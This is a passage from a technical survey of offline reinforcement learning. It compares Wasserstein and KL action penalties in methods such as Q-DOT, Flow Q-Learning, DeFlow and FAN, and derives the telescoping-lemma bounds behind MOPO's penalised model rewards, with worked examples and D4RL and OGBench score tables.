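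Omura and colleagues also found that, on Hopper and Walker2d data, the trained map moved actions from low-reward runs further than actions from high-reward runs, as one would hope. The pattern was much less clear on HalfCheetah.

### The policy that acts

T needs a recorded action as its input, so it cannot act in a state that is not in the log. Q-DOT therefore trains a second policy to control the robot. This policy imitates the moved actions by advantage-weighted regression, which maximises

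E[ exp( k (Q(s,T(s,a)) − V(s)) ) · log π(T(s,a)|s) ].

The exponential gives more weight to moved actions whose estimated value is well above V(s), and the constant k sets how much more.

This objective contains no distance, so the Wasserstein penalty constrains the second policy only indirectly, through the actions it imitates. Suppose the log contains two torques equally often in some state, one unit apart, and the map leaves both unchanged. The penalty is then zero. If their advantages differ by 1 and k = 3, the value used for locomotion, their weights differ by a factor of e³, or about 20. The second policy then picks the better torque about 95 per cent of the time, so its W2² from β is about 0.45. The second policy can therefore be far from β even when the map is not, although this is harmless here because both torques are in the log. A policy that cannot represent two separate peaks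 may also put probability on torques between them. In unrecorded states, the objective does not constrain the second policy, so its actions depend on how the network generalises.

The Wasserstein penalty also does little to protect the value estimates, because Q-DOT's critic comes from Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a 2021 method that never evaluates unrecorded actions during critic training. IQL fits V(s) to the Q-values of recorded actions with a squared error weighted by τ where Q exceeds V and by 1 − τ elsewhere. If two equally common actions have Q-values of 0 and 1, the fitted V is τ. With τ = 0.9, V is therefore close to the maximum over the recorded actions. Q-DOT has no penalty in the value target, so it corresponds to BRAC's policy-only form.

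Omura and colleagues gave the discriminator version the same critic. Each score is the total over the datasets in that group. In antmaze, a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze, and in kitchen, a robot arm operates appliances.

| D4RL group | Q-DOT | W1 with discriminator | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 712.4 | about 480 | 692.4 |
| Antmaze (6 datasets) | 382.0 | 243.3 | 378.0 |
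| Kitchen (3 datasets) | 178.3 | 50.4 | 159.8 |

Q-DOT scores far higher than the discriminator version, which does worse than even plain imitation on some datasets. On the hopper dataset that mixes medium and expert runs, the discriminator version scored 17.6 and plain imitation scored 52.5. On the kitchen dataset with complete demonstrations, the scores were 4.2 and 65.0. With an accurate distance and a large enough α, a penalised policy imitates the recorded actions, so it should do at least as well as plain imitation. Omura and colleagues tried weights as high as 400 and still got these results. The discriminator version therefore seems to fail because it estimates the distance poorly, not because it penalises distance.

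Comparing Q-DOT with IQL is a better test of what the map adds, because the two methods learn values in the same way. Q-DOT leads by an average of 2.2 points on the locomotion datasets and 0.7 on the antmaze datasets. In kitchen, it scored 25 points higher than IQL on one dataset, 8 lower on another and about the same on the third. The IQL scores come from the original IQL paper, whereas Omura and colleagues tuned α and k for each group. These results are modest evidence for moving the actions before imitating them.

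### Matching a flow model

TD3+BC, from 2021, already used a much simpler Wasserstein penalty. It trains a policy that takes a single action in each state, and penalises the squared gap between that action and the recorded one. Such a policy has only one coupling with β, so the mean squared gap is exactly W2², as Omura and colleagues point out. *Flow Q-Learning* instead classes TD3+BC as a KL method, because fitting a Gaussian of fixed width by maximum likelihood gives the same squared error. Both descriptions are correct, so comparing TD3+BC with a newer method does not show whether a Wasserstein or a KL penalty works better.

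TD3+BC learns one action per state, which summarizes varied data poorly. *Flow Q-Learning* (FQL) instead starts by training a flow model to imitate the recorded actions. The program draws a recorded action a, a noise vector z from a standard normal distribution and a time t between 0 and 1, then fits a velocity field v at the point (1 − t)z + ta to the direction a − z. To produce an action F(s,z), it starts from fresh noise z and takes ten small steps along v. These steps can transform the normal distribution into almost any other, so F can imitate action distributions with several peaks.

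Maximising Q directly through F would mean propagating gradients back through all ten steps, which is slow and often unstable. FQL therefore trains F only to imitate and adds a second network, G(s,z), that produces an action in one step. G maximises

E[ Q(s,G(s,z)) − α |G(s,z) − F(s,z)|² ].

Both networks receive the same noise. After training, only G is used to select actions. The critic's target uses G's actions at the next state without subtracting a distance penalty, so this too is a policy-only penalty.

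The two outputs for the same noise form a coupling, so their mean squared gap, the matching loss, is at least W2² in every state:

E_z |G(s,z) − F(s,z)|² ≥ W2²(π,β̂).

Here π and β̂ are the distributions of G(s,z) and F(s,z), and averaging over the recorded states preserves the inequality.

The bound can be loose. If F(s,z) = z and G(s,z) = −z in one dimension, both networks produce a standard normal distribution, so W2 is 0, but the matching loss is E|2z|² = 4. The loss penalizes the policy for mapping noise to actions differently from the imitator, even though their actions have the same distribution.

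For a fixed Q, this slack disappears once G is fully optimised. For each z, the best output is the action b that maximises Q(s,b) − α|b − F(s,z)|². Q-DOT solves the same problem with the recorded action in place of F(s,z), so the best G is again the gradient of a convex function applied to F's output, and the coupling is optimal. Slack during training makes the penalty larger than necessary, which is a safer error for a method that relies on pessimism than the too-small penalty an undertrained discriminator produces. However, the bound applies to β̂ and doesn't cover errors in imitating β.

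*Flow Q-Learning* reports results on 73 tasks, 18 from D4RL and 55 from OGBench, a newer benchmark of robot locomotion and manipulation that reports scores as percentage success rates. Five of the OGBench tasks provide only camera images. The closest comparison is with ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC that uses simple one-peaked policies and squared-error penalties in both the policy update and the value target.

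| Task group | FQL | ReBRAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench from robot state (50 tasks) | 43.8 | 31.0 | 23.4 |
| OGBench from images (5 tasks) | 65 | 60 | 42 |
| D4RL antmaze (6 tasks) | 84 | 78 | 57 |
| D4RL adroit, a robot hand (12 tasks) | 52 | 59 | 53 |

Nearly half of FQL's lead over ReBRAC on the 50 state-based tasks comes from five tasks in which a four-legged robot pushes a ball, where FQL scored 60 and ReBRAC scored 0. ReBRAC did better in the largest mazes, scoring 26 to FQL's 9. Both methods penalise a squared distance between actions, so a Wasserstein penalty alone cannot explain FQL's gains.

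### Small corrections and cheaper penalties

FQL compresses a ten-step flow into a single step, which may lose some of the variety that the flow captured. Mu and Zhang (2026), in *DeFlow*, keep the full flow at deployment and train a small network f to correct each action it proposes:

a = F(s,z) + f(s,F(s,z)).

The gradients of Q reach only f, so training again avoids propagating them through the ten steps. Mu and Zhang set a limit δ on the mean squared correction per action coordinate. The program raises α when this mean exceeds δ and lowers it otherwise.

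Pairing each proposal with its corrected version gives a coupling of the flow and the policy, so in each state W2² between them is at most E|f|². If the limit holds, the average of W2² over states is at most dδ, where d is the number of action coordinates. With d = 5 and δ = 0.001, that is 0.005, or a typical move of about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the limit applies only to the average, one state in a hundred could have a W2² of 0.5, a typical move of about 0.7, if the policy matched the flow everywhere else. As Mu and Zhang note, adjusting α encourages the policy to stay within the limit but does not guarantee it, and staying close to the flow does not ensure that an action has support in the data.

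*Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (the method is called FAN) keeps FQL's one-step policy but avoids running the flow for ten steps to compute the penalty. Imagine the straight line from the noise z to the policy's action G(s,z). Travelling along it takes a constant velocity of G(s,z) − z. FAN picks a random point x on this line, at time t, and penalises the squared difference from the flow's velocity there:

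| (G(s,z) − z) − v(s,t,x) |².

FAN computes its penalty with a single evaluation of the flow network. It can subtract this penalty from the value target as well as in the policy update, with a separate weight for each, as in BRAC's value-penalty form.

Let e(t) be the gap at time t between the straight line and the flow's own path from the same z. The gap starts at 0 and grows no faster than the velocity difference at that time plus L·e(t), where L is the Lipschitz constant of the velocity field. An early difference can therefore grow by a factor of at most e^L by the end. Squaring and averaging gives the factor e^(2L) in the earlier bound on W2². A policy that copies the flow exactly has zero FQL loss, but this penalty is zero for it only if the flow's paths are straight. For example, if the log contains torques of −1 and 1 equally often, the flow carries z = 0.5 to 1, so the line's velocity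 is 0.5. But the flow's velocity at t = 0 is −0.5, because it points towards the average torque of 0. The squared difference for a perfect copy is therefore 1 at t = 0.

The table compares the three methods on the OGBench groups that both 2026 papers cover. Each score is an average over five tasks.

| OGBench group | FQL | DeFlow | FAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a ball (antsoccer) | 60 | 67 | 60 |
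| Two cubes | 29 | 40 | 46 |
| Drawer, window and locks (scene) | 56 | 51 | 58 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 30 | 43 | 100 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 17 | 11 | 42 |

Across all 50 state-based tasks, DeFlow averages 45.4 against FQL's 43.8, but it scores lower on one of the humanoid mazes (48 against 58). Mu and Zhang therefore limit their claim for DeFlow mainly to manipulation tasks where the data contain several distinct ways of acting. FAN scores higher, but it also replaces the critic with one that takes a noise input, so that it can represent a spread of possible returns. The new critic's training targets use values near the top of that spread.

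### Is it the distance or the richer policy?

These methods often change the policy network, the way it learns from Q and the penalty all at once. *Flow Q-Learning* (FQL) includes, as controls, three other methods with the same flow architecture and code. The first imitates recorded actions, weighted by their advantage, and averages 16.0 on the 50 state-based OGBench tasks. The second propagates the gradients of Q through every step of the flow and averages 28.6. The third draws many actions from an imitation policy, executes the one with the highest Q and averages 30.2. FQL averages 43.8. ReBRAC averages 31.0 with a simple one-peaked policy, slightly more than the best of the three controls, so an expressive policy is not enough by itself.

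The paper attributes FQL's advantage to the way it trains the policy on Q. The comparison with the second method comes closest to testing this, but FQL differs from that method both in not propagating gradients through the flow's steps and in replacing the flow's imitation loss with a penalty that bounds W2². Either difference, or both, could have produced the 15-point gain.

DeFlow's ablations isolate the effect of closeness better. On a manipulation task, Mu and Zhang varied only the limit δ.

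| Limit δ | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 55 | 50 | 27 | 8 | 4 |

The policy network is equally expressive in every column, so the drop must come from letting the policy move further from the flow. This is direct evidence that limiting the distance helps on this task, although limiting some other measure of distance might have worked as well. Imitation alone was not enough either. When Mu and Zhang switched off the correction in trained policies, success fell from 62 to 10 per cent on a task with two cubes and from 35 to 0.5 per cent on a 3×3 puzzle. In another test, they trained f without the proposed action as an input, so every proposal in a state received the same shift, and the score fell from 40 to 5. Different actions in the same state evidently need different corrections, which a map like Q-DOT's also allows.

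The FAN paper compares its own penalty with FQL's matching loss and ReBRAC's squared error, using its new critic with all three. FAN's penalty was best or within 5 per cent of the best on four of five OGBench tasks. However, FQL's loss acts only on the policy, whereas FAN's penalty can also enter the value target, so part of the difference may come from where the penalty is subtracted. The paper also compares the full method with a version that keeps FAN's penalty but uses an ordinary critic. The full method was again best or nearly best on four of the five tasks, so the new critic also contributes to FAN's headline scores.

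An expressive policy can also do well without an explicit Wasserstein penalty. In *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, Nguyen and Yoo (2025) train a flow to predict its average velocity over the whole path from noise to action. The flow can then generate an action in one step, without a separate imitator or a matching loss. The policy maximises Q while its ordinary imitation loss keeps it near the data. In their comparison, it averaged 92.5 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 79.2 for FQL and 87.9 for a diffusion policy, a related generator that needed five steps per action. Q-DOT's total of 712.4 also averages 79.2 per dataset. On the kitchen tasks, One-Step Flow Q-Learning scored 67.0 and FQL 53.1, a gap that Nguyen and Yoo attribute to the limited expressiveness of FQL's one-step policy.

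Their results show that high scores do not require a bound on W2², but distance between actions may still matter, because the imitation loss in their method is a squared error between velocities, which have the same units as the actions. An experiment to isolate the effect of the squared distance would have to keep the flow policy and the critic and replace only that distance, for example with a KL penalty. BRAC made a similar swap with simple policies and found no advantage for W1, but the comparison had to rely on the discriminator that later failed on D4RL.

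## How much can an error in the learned dynamics change the predicted return?

When a dynamics model mispredicts the next state, the mistake also changes which states come later, so it is not obvious how an error per step affects the predicted return. Yu and colleagues start from the telescoping lemma, an exact formula for the gap between the predicted and true returns, and use it to derive a penalty on the reward. The penalized return in the model is a lower bound on the true return.

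### Replacing the dynamics one step at a time

Let T(s,a) be the true distribution of the next state and T̂(s,a) the distribution the model predicts. J(π) is the expected return of policy π under the true dynamics, and Ĵ(π) is its expected return in the model. V is the value function of π under the true dynamics. We assume for now that the reward function is known.

Imagine runs that follow the model for the first j steps and the true dynamics from then on, and let J_j be their expected return. Then J_0 is the true return, and J_j approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows. The gap Ĵ(π) − J(π) is therefore the sum of the differences J_{j+1} − J_j. In each difference, the two kinds of run are identical until they reach state s_j and choose action a_j. One then draws the next state from T̂ and the other from T. After that both follow the true dynamics, so the next state is worth V(s′) in either case. Hence

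J_{j+1} − J_j = γ^(j+1) E[ G(s_j,a_j) ],

where G is the one-step error in expected next-state value:

G(s,a) = E[V(s′)] with s′ from T̂(s,a) − E[V(s′)] with s′ from T(s,a).

Adding up the differences gives the telescoping lemma:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ E[ G(s₀,a₀) + γ G(s₁,a₁) + γ² G(s₂,a₂) + … ],

with states and actions from running π in the model.

A two-state example lets us check the lemma by hand. A robot that leans forward as it walks earns 1 per step while upright and nothing once it has fallen, and it never gets up. Its true probability of staying upright is 0.90 per step, but the model predicts 0.95. With γ = 0.99, the true return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.90) = 9.17 and the predicted return is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.95) = 16.81, a gap of 7.63. According to the lemma, each upright step contributes γG = 0.99 × 0.05 × 9.17 = 0.454 to the gap. The discounted number of upright steps in the model is 16.81,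 so the lemma also gives a gap of 0.454 × 16.81 = 7.63.

The lemma combines the path in the model with values under the true dynamics. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) proves and uses the reverse version, which sums the errors along the true path and measures them with the model's value function. In the example, this gives 0.99 × 0.05 × 16.81 × 9.17, which is also 7.63. The first version is more convenient for designing a penalty because a program can simulate the path in the model, but the program cannot compute G, which requires both T and V.

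### Bounding the error of a single step

G is the difference between the averages of V under T̂ and T. An assumption about V therefore makes it possible to bound |G| using a distance between T̂ and T, as assumptions about the error in Q did for action penalties.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and

|G(s,a)| ≤ 100 · TV( T̂(s,a), T(s,a) ).

If V has Lipschitz constant L_V in the state, then

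|G(s,a)| ≤ L_V · W1( T̂(s,a), T(s,a) ).

Total variation (TV) again has a maximum of 1, and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Some papers define TV as twice this value, so the definition matters when setting a penalty. Yu and colleagues use the doubled definition, but equate TV in an appendix with the largest difference in probability. Their constant, the largest reward divided by 1 − γ, is correct for the doubled version. It is also correct for the undoubled version if rewards are never negative, as here. If rewards range from −1 to 1, V ranges from −100 to 100, and the undoubled version needs a constant of 200.

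*Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Cater and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the largest |V| by the sum of absolute differences in probability, which is twice the total variation. For the walking robot, this gives a limit twice as high as necessary. Subtracting 50 from V everywhere leaves G unchanged and halves the largest |V|, which recovers the factor of 100. The paper also notes that if V were constant, any model would have zero error in this sense. Neither bound on |G| accounts for this, because both allow for the worst V that satisfies the assumption.

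The next table uses γ = 0.99, rewards from 0 to 1 and the same error at every step.

| | Total variation | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the model per step | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Assumption about V | Range of 100 | Lipschitz constant of 10 |
| Largest effect per step, γ\|G\| | 4.95 | 0.198 |
| Largest effect on the return | 495 | 19.8 |

The total variation bound allows an error of 4.95 per step, although the reward per step is never more than 1. The limit of 495 on the error in the return is uninformative, since two returns between 0 and 100 cannot differ by more than 100. The bound per step is smaller than the largest reward only if the total variation is below about 0.01. In the leaning example, the total variation is exactly 0.05 and the real effect is 0.454 per upright step. The bound is eleven times too high because it allows for a fall to reduce the return by 100, when the expected return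 of an upright robot that leans is only 9.17.

If the robot and the model are both deterministic, total variation is 1 whenever the prediction is inexact, as it was for deterministic policies. An error of a thousandth of a degree in a joint angle then counts for 99 per step, whereas W1 is the distance between the predicted and actual next states.

Yu and colleagues still prefer total variation unless something is known about the task, because bounded rewards are a very mild assumption and an offline learner generally cannot verify that V is Lipschitz. Their caution is reasonable, but such a weak assumption often gives a bound too loose to use. They also mention a third option, MMD, which requires V to have a limited norm in the space that the kernel defines, and this is no easier to verify than the Lipschitz condition.

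W1 predicts value error better than total variation or KL when nearby states have similar values. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on 100,000 randomly generated processes with ten states each, pairing every process with a random model. When each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states earned similar amounts, the model's W1 error correlated more closely with the error in predicted value than the other two measures did, but W1 had no advantage when rewards were random.

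### A penalised reward that gives a lower bound

Let c be the constant in whichever bound applies: 100 for total variation, or L_V for W1. Suppose also that we have an admissible error estimator, a function u(s,a) that is never smaller than the distance between T̂(s,a) and T(s,a). Then |G(s,a)| ≤ c·u(s,a) everywhere. Set λ = γc and subtract λu from the reward:

r_pen(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ u(s,a).

Let J_pen(π) be the return of π in the model with this reward. Rearranging the telescoping lemma and applying the bound at every step gives

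J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t ( r − γG ) ] ≥ E[ Σ γ^t ( r − λu ) ] = J_pen(π),

where both sums run along the path of π in the model. The penalised return is thus a lower bound on the true return, for every policy at once. A program can calculate all of it without touching the real robot, provided that it has u and λ. How to obtain a usable u without knowing the true dynamics is a separate problem.

The penalty is part of the reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise J_pen, and the policy can pass through a few uncertain states if they lead to enough reward.

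In the leaning example, take λ = 99 and u = 0.05 while the robot is upright, with u = 0 once it has fallen. The penalised reward for an upright step is 1 − 4.95 = −3.95, and the penalised return is −3.95 × 16.81 = −66. This is a valid lower bound on the true return of 9.17, but it is useless because no return can be negative. A policy that falls over immediately has a penalised return of almost zero, so maximising J_pen would teach the robot to fall. An overly large constant can therefore change which policy comes out best, as well as loosen the guarantee. If we knew that values range only from 0 to 9.17, λ would be 9.08, the penalty would be 0.454, and the penalised return would equal the true return.

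If the program must also learn the reward function, Yu and colleagues treat the reward as an extra part of the next state, so that u covers errors in both. Reward errors matter less than transition errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the classical simulation lemma, in which a reward error counts once for each of the 1/(1 − γ) effective steps. An error in the transition probabilities counts 1/(1 − γ) times as much as that, because a wrong next state can affect all later rewards. For the walking robot, a reward error of 0.05 changes the return by at most 5, whereas a total variation of 0.05 gives the limit of 495 in the table.

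### The theorem in three inequalities

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return. For any policy π, let U(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along its path in the model:

U(π) = E[ u(s₀,a₀) + γ u(s₁,a₁) + γ² u(s₂,a₂) + … ].

The main theorem of Yu and colleagues is that for every π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ U(π).

The proof is a chain of three inequalities:

J(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π̂) ≥ J_pen(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λ U(π).

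The first inequality holds because the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return, and the second because π̂ maximises the penalised return. For the third, J_pen(π) is Ĵ(π) − λU(π) by definition. The telescoping lemma bounds the gap between Ĵ(π) and J(π) in both directions, so Ĵ(π) is at least J(π) − λU(π), and J_pen(π) is therefore at least J(π) − 2λU(π). One λU(π) is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model underestimating π's return.

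The action penalty gave a theorem of the same form for a single decision, with 2L · W1(π*,β) in place of 2λU(π). Here too, the bound includes the penalty only for the competitor π, so the model may be very wrong away from π's path, as long as u is large enough to cover the errors there.

Suppose λ = 9.9, as in the W1 column, and there are two policies. The first has a true return of 60 and an average error estimate of 0.001 per discounted step, so U = 0.1. The second has a true return of 90 and an average estimate of 0.02, so U = 2. The theorem guarantees that π̂ has a true return of at least 60 − 1.98 = 58.0 based on the first policy and at least 90 − 39.6 = 50.4 based on the second. Both bounds hold, so the return of π̂ is at least 58.0 and possibly much higher. The theorem applies to all competing policies at once, so nobody has to decide in advance how much model error to accept.

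### Compared with the behaviour policy and the optimal policy

Setting π = β gives J(π̂) ≥ J(β) − 2λU(β), so the learned policy does at most 2λU(β) worse than β. The model was fitted to data from β, so u should be small for the states and actions that β visits, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the learned policy should do at least as well as β. But with λ = 9.9 and an average estimate of 0.002, the bound still allows a loss of up to 4.0. Perfect imitation of β would lose nothing, so this part of the theorem limits the loss but does not guarantee an improvement over β.

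U(β) may also be larger than one would expect from the model's fit to the log, because the sum follows β's simulated path rather than its recorded one. Small errors can carry the simulation away from the data, to states where the model is less accurate. In *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021) call the resulting error in the return of the data-collecting policy the on-policy model error. They show that the true improvement from one policy to the next is at least the improvement in the model minus both this error and the corresponding error for the new policy. For short simulated runs, their upper bound on the on-policy error grows with the square of the number of steps.

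Their remedy, for online learning, is to replay recorded transitions and use the model only to predict how the next state would change if the state or action were different. When the policy repeats the recorded actions, the predicted change is zero and the simulated run reproduces the log. In the offline setting, a comparison with β can avoid the on-policy error even more simply, by estimating J(β) from the logged returns instead of the model. If J_pen(π̂) exceeds the average discounted return of the logged episodes by more than sampling error, and u is admissible, then π̂ is better than β.

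For an optimal policy π*, the theorem limits the loss to 2λU(π*). This is small if the model is accurate along the path π* takes in the model, which is plausible when the log contains good behaviour or the dynamics are simple enough to extrapolate. With a perfect model and u = 0, the method finds the optimal policy. If the best gait passes through postures that no log contains, U(π*) may be so large that the bound is useless for π*, though the theorem still limits the loss relative to policies with smaller U.

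### How a small error compounds

The telescoping lemma adds up one-step errors, so it does not seem to account for how a long simulation drifts off course. Asadi, Misra and Littman study this drift directly. They fix a sequence of actions in advance and assume that the W1 distance between T̂(s,a) and T(s,a) is at most Δ for every state and action. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics in the state, so that moving the current state by one unit moves the distribution of the next state by at most K in W1.

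After n steps, let δ_n be the W1 distance between the predicted and the true distribution of states. The next step multiplies the existing distance by at most K, and the model adds at most Δ of its own:

δ_{n+1} ≤ K δ_n + Δ.

Starting from zero distance, this gives

δ_n ≤ Δ ( 1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1) ).

For a one-step error of 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Steps | K = 0.9 | K = 1.0 | K = 1.1 |
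|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

With K = 0.9, each error shrinks over later steps, and the total never exceeds 0.10. With K = 1.0, the errors add up. With K = 1.1, an error made at the first step is more than a hundred times larger by the fiftieth. The distance equals the bound at every step if the true next state is Ks and the model always predicts Ks + Δ. It would grow more slowly if the model's errors pointed in different directions.

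The proof works with the Lipschitz constant of either the true dynamics or the model, so K can be the smaller of the two. This suggests training a model to be smooth. Asadi and colleagues fitted neural network models of two standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum, while limiting the size of the networks' weights. They then trained policies in those models. An intermediate limit gave the best policies for both problems. A very tight limit presumably keeps K low but prevents the model from fitting the data, which increases Δ.

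The error also depends on whether the actions are fixed in advance, because a policy that reacts to the state can correct a disturbance. Suppose the true next state is 1.1s + a and the model predicts 1.1s + a + 0.01. If the robot plays back a fixed list of actions, the predicted and true states are 11.6 apart after 50 steps. If it follows the policy a = −0.3s, the true next state is 0.8s and the model predicts 0.8s + 0.01, so the distance never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. The robot's states under a good balancing policy can therefore be easy to predict even when the robot is unstable without it.

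In the telescoping lemma, this amplification is hidden in V. Asadi and colleagues also bound the error in the value of a state when the reward has Lipschitz constant L_r and there is only one possible action:

| error in value | ≤ γ L_r Δ / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γK) ).

They state this for K below ½, but the sums in the proof converge whenever γK is below 1. With only one action, V and Q are the same, and L_r/(1 − γK) is the earlier limit on their Lipschitz constant, L_V. The formula therefore becomes γ L_V Δ/(1 − γ), as in the W1 bound. With L_r = 1 and γ = 0.99, L_V is about 9.2 for K = 0.9 and 100 for K = 1.0. A one-step error of 0.01 then changes the return by at most 9.1 for K = 0.9 and 99 for K = 1.0. For K = 1.1, the series diverges and the formula gives no limit, so a W1 penalty derived from it has no finite weight λ.

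### Averaging the error over the data

An admissible estimator must be at least as large as the model's error at every state and action, and Asadi and colleagues' bound uses the largest error anywhere. Training and validation measure only the average error over the data. Dann and colleagues' 2026 guarantee uses this average, but it also requires an assumption about coverage.

Let d_π(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times that π visits (s,a) under the true dynamics, and let p(s,a) be the share of the data at that pair. Suppose there is a number κ such that d_π(s,a) ≤ κ p(s,a) for all pairs and all policies in some class. The mirror-image lemma bounds the gap in return by γL_V times the sum of d_π · W1 over all pairs, where L_V now belongs to the value function in the model. Replacing d_π by κp gives

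| Ĵ(π) − J(π) | ≤ γ L_V κ · E_data[ W1( T̂(s,a), T(s,a) ) ]

for every policy in the class. The visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) while the shares add up to 1, so with γ = 0.99, κ is at least 100. It equals 100 only if the data match the visits of every policy in the class exactly.

For example, suppose the model's W1 error is 1 on one per cent of the data and 0.01 on the rest, with L_V = 10. A bound based on the largest error allows a gap of 990. The average error is about 0.02, so the new bound allows a gap of 19.7 when κ = 100. If some policy visits part of the data five times as often as that part occurs in the dataset, κ is 500 and the new bound rises to 98.5, nearly the whole range of possible returns.

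The average error and L_V in this bound are easier to obtain than their counterparts in the earlier bounds. Pairing each recorded next state in held-out data with a prediction from the model couples the true and predicted distributions, so the average distance between paired states is at least the average W1, apart from sampling error. L_V describes values inside the model, so a program can analyze it without access to the true dynamics.

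The survey by Luo and colleagues gives another bound that averages over the data. It replaces κ with a limit on the KL divergence between π and the data-collecting policy in every state. With γ = 0.99, the policy's contribution to the bound is about 28,000 times the square root of the KL divergence. Keeping this contribution below 1 would require a KL divergence of at most about one billionth, so π could hardly differ from the data-collecting policy.

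Coverage is also a strong assumption, because κ is infinite if any policy in the class reaches states that are missing from the log. Yu and colleagues' guarantee needs the model error to be small only along the path of the policy they compare against, because their penalty discourages π̂ from going elsewhere. Dann and colleagues' guarantee has no penalty, so it needs coverage for every policy that might look best in the model. They reduce κ by collecting new data where the model is wrong. When that is impossible, they suggest reweighting the existing data, but they did not test this. Reweighting cannot help in states with no data, so an offline learner can make κ finite only by excluding the policies that reach those states.

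## How can model error be penalised when the true dynamics are unknown?

The lower-bound theorem requires an admissible error estimator u(s,a), which must never fall below the model's true error. Nobody can compute that error away from the data, because the log contains no next states for actions that only the new policy would take. Practical algorithms instead use a stand-in, such as the spread of a prediction or the disagreement between several networks. Their designers hope that it rises and falls with the true error, but the proof no longer applies. Researchers can check how well a stand-in follows the error only on tasks where they also have the true simulator.

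### MOPO's algorithm

MOPO, the algorithm that Yu and colleagues built on their theorem, starts with seven neural networks. Each one takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward, with a mean and a standard deviation for every coordinate. The networks train independently on the log by maximum likelihood. MOPO generates its simulated steps with the five that predict 1,000 held-out transitions best. Policy training then repeats this loop:

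1. Draw a starting state from the log.
2. Let the current policy choose an action, pick one of the five networks at random, and sample the next state and reward from its normal distribution.
3. Subtract λu(s,a) from the reward and store the transition.
4. Continue from the new state, for one or five steps in total on D4RL.
5. Update the policy with SAC, on batches that contain 5 per cent real transitions and 95 per cent simulated ones.

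MOPO sets u to the largest spread predicted by any network in the ensemble. A network's spread is the square root of the sum of its squared standard deviations.

This is not a Wasserstein distance, and nobody has proved that it is an upper bound on one. The simulated robots are deterministic, so the true next state is a single point m. The W2 distance between m and a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, … satisfies

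W2² = |μ − m|² + σ₁² + σ₂² + …

MOPO's penalty covers the predicted spread but omits the error in the mean. If a network predicts a hip angle of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the true angle is 0.80, then W2 is 0.30, but the penalty is based only on the 0.01. Maximum likelihood training widens the predicted spread where the network fits the recorded transitions badly, but not necessarily where there are no transitions.

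Random dynamics cause the opposite mistake. If gusts of wind push the robot and a network describes their effect perfectly, its error is zero, but MOPO still deducts a penalty for the spread. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no guarantee. They tune λ because its theoretical value is too small if u underestimates the error and too large if u overestimates it.

### Varied data and narrow data

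To test whether a policy can go beyond the data it learns from, Yu and colleagues trained SAC to make the halfcheetah robot run, kept every transition from that training, and then changed the reward to favour height as well. None of the policies that produced the data had been rewarded for jumping. On the new task, halfcheetah-jump, MOPO's average return was 4,016.6, compared with 1,808.6 for the best episode in the data. MBPO, the unpenalised method that MOPO extends, averaged 2,971.4, with a standard deviation between runs of 1,262 against MOPO's 144. When Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from MOPO, its average return fell to −980.8 with a standard deviation of 5,625, so some runs must have gone well and others very badly.

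A second task used a four-legged robot that had learned to run straight ahead, and rewarded it for running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO's return was 2,530.9, compared with 2,311.9 for the best recorded episode and 13.6 for MBPO. An action penalty did nearly as well on this task, with a return of 2,333, but the best action penalty reached only 1,069.9 on halfcheetah-jump. MOPO no longer beat the best recorded episode when the new task was further from the data. At 45 degrees its return was 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best recorded episode, and at 60 degrees it was 841, compared with 1,954.

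The table below shows MOPO's D4RL scores from 2020. The mixed datasets contain everything SAC stored during training, and the medium-expert datasets combine data from a fully trained policy with data from a weaker one.

| Dataset | Robot | MOPO | No penalty (MBPO) | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | halfcheetah | 53.1 | 47.3 | 38.4 |
| Mixed | hopper | 67.5 | 49.8 | 11.8 |
| Mixed | walker2d | 39.0 | 22.2 | 11.3 |
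| Medium | halfcheetah | 42.3 | 28.3 | 36.1 |
| Medium | hopper | 28.0 | 4.9 | 29.0 |
| Medium | walker2d | 17.8 | 12.7 | 6.6 |
| Medium-expert | halfcheetah | 63.3 | 9.7 | 35.8 |
| Medium-expert | hopper | 23.7 | 56.0 | 111.9 |
| Medium-expert | walker2d | 44.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

MOPO did best on the varied, mixed data. On hopper medium-expert it scored far below imitation and below the version without a penalty. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in the medium datasets vary too little for a model to generalise. The same could be true of hopper medium-expert, since a network trained on only one torque per posture has no data from which to predict the effect of a different torque.

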